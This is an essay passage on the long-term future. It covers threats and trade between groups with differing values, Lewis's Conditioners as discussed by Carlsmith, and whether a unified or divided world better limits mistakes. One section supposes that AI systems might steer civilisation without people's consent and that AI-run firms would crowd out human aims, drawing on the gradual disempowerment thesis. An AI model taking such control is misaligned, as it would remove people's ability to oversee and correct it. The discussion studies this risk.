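Threats are a more serious danger. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Even rare threats could do enormous damage if people carry them out. Suppose 98% of all resources go to good ends and 2% to carrying out threats, and each unit used for threats does 50 times as much harm as a unit used for good ends does good. The total is 98 − (2 × 50) = −2, so the future is slightly worse than nothing.

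Trade can also fail because a few people hold all the power and none of them holds the best views, or because a majority bans something that it mildly dislikes but a minority treasures. Extinction, a future shaped by evolutionary pressures, or an early, irreversible decision would prevent both convergence and trade.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised the figure to nearly 10% after coming across some of these arguments, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further. These are personal judgements that nobody could check. The prospect of trade seems to have made him considerably more optimistic, though still not very hopeful.

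Successful trade would make civilisation more capable without making it a single agent. The parties would need foresight and reliable agreements, but they would benefit most when their aims differed.

### Artificial intelligence as helper, chooser and competitor

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect AI to affect both foresight and coordination. It could show people more of the consequences of their actions, and negotiate for thousands of organisations at once. Two governments could each let an AI negotiator see their secrets, then delete it once they had a deal so that nothing leaked. But AI systems might also do the steering themselves, with or without people's consent. A small group could use them to run a large territory without relying on deputies it couldn't trust. And companies run by AI might compete more fiercely than companies whose staff have consciences, leaving less room for any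 aim except growth. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Douglas co-wrote, develops this last worry. States and economies serve people fairly well now partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work, every state could become like them, even if no AI system ever sought power. The paper's suggested remedies include better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, abilities that a Choice Transition would also require.

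Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike for protection against AI. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause upheaval, perhaps enough to delay or prevent the technology, so that the prediction defeats itself as Marx's did. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. But Jedlička also foresees hostile blocs of "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", and says that nobody can predict how their conflict would end. A civilisation in that state would be less passive but no more of an agent, because people would be resisting change without steering it. Another reply, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, points out that the original argument relies on institutions serving people well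 enough today for their mistakes to be correctable. If institutions serve people less well than that, the remedies proposed in the original paper may not work.

### One part steering in the name of all

When people speak of humanity taking control of its future, they may mean that some people will control others. The writer C. S. Lewis made this objection in the 1940s. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *On the abolition of man*, an essay named after Lewis's book, Lewis saw every new power over nature as a power that some people hold over others, and that earlier generations hold over later ones. Lewis imagined a generation that had learned to decide what its descendants would value. A small group within it, whom he called the Conditioners, would make that decision, and the conquest of nature would end in "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions". Later generations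 might own wonderful machines, but the Conditioners would already have decided what those generations would want to do with them.

Parents and teachers have always tried to shape what children value. Lewis thought they differed from the Conditioners because they passed on a morality that they believed bound them too, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. The Conditioners would recognise no such morality, and would be more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

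Carlsmith takes the danger seriously and thinks the present generation could plausibly end up in a similar position. A fair vote would not remove the problem, because the people alive today are a tiny group compared with all those who might live later.

But Carlsmith denies that shaping future values has to be tyranny. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who will care only about making paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy and beauty. Creating Bob is quite different from breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain, because no one has overridden Bob's wishes. He thinks and decides for himself, even if his creator correctly predicted what he would decide. If a choice can't be free when it has causes, then choices that nobody planned aren't free either, so the Conditioners would make no difference. Lewis's standard would also condemn parents who don't believe in an objective morality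 but teach their children to share, because a small child has no settled values for them to consult.

This is a convincing reply to the charge that later generations would be slaves, but a weaker one to the worry that the Conditioners might be wrong. If Bob's creator had mistaken views about what is worth loving, Bob would probably share them, and so might everyone after him. Carlsmith accepts a version of this worry: if there is a moral truth, people who have stopped looking for it could build a future in which no one ever finds it.

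### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

A divided world has several ways to limit the damage when one state goes wrong. Bostrom points out that the state's rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and its reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. East Germans, for example, could see on West German television how much richer their neighbours were. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, which would have no neighbours. If surveillance and other security technology also prevented any internal challenge, it might last for ever.

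Suppose each society has a 30% chance of settling on ruinous values. If there is only one, there is a 30% chance that everything goes wrong. With ten independent societies, the average loss is still 30%, but the chance that all ten go wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000. Societies that avoid the mistake can then help or replace the others, which also reduces the average loss.

Other mistakes also harm societies that didn't make them. If each of ten states has an independent 5% chance of starting a war that destroys everyone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Under a single, equally reckless government, the risk would be 5%. Division is therefore safer when each society bears the results of its own errors, as is mostly the case with values and constitutions. Unity is safer when one society's error can ruin the rest, as is mostly the case with engineered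 diseases and nuclear weapons.

People in a unified world might also stop learning which institutions work. The best existing ones came from trying many arrangements rather than from designing them from first principles, and it became clear which worked partly because different countries had chosen differently. Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies, much as a federal state lets its provinces try different policies. It could even be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security.

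Internal variety lasts only as long as the central government permits it. A province can show that a different school system works better, but it can't easily show that the world would be better off with a different central government, because that government would be judging an experiment on itself.

Avoiding unity would also be difficult. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas observe that preventing a Choice Transition would itself take a good deal of deliberate steering, because people would have to stop anyone else from bringing one about. They hope instead that a broad coalition will become able to steer before any single actor can seize control. Such a coalition could limit itself to dangers that cross borders, which would also fit what people already agree they want to avoid.

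The Montreal Protocol covers one group of chemicals, and any member may leave with a year's notice. These limits make it hard to abuse. An agreement on engineered diseases might not be able to let members leave, because one defector could cause a disaster. But an authority strong enough to hold every state to the agreement could also demand other things.
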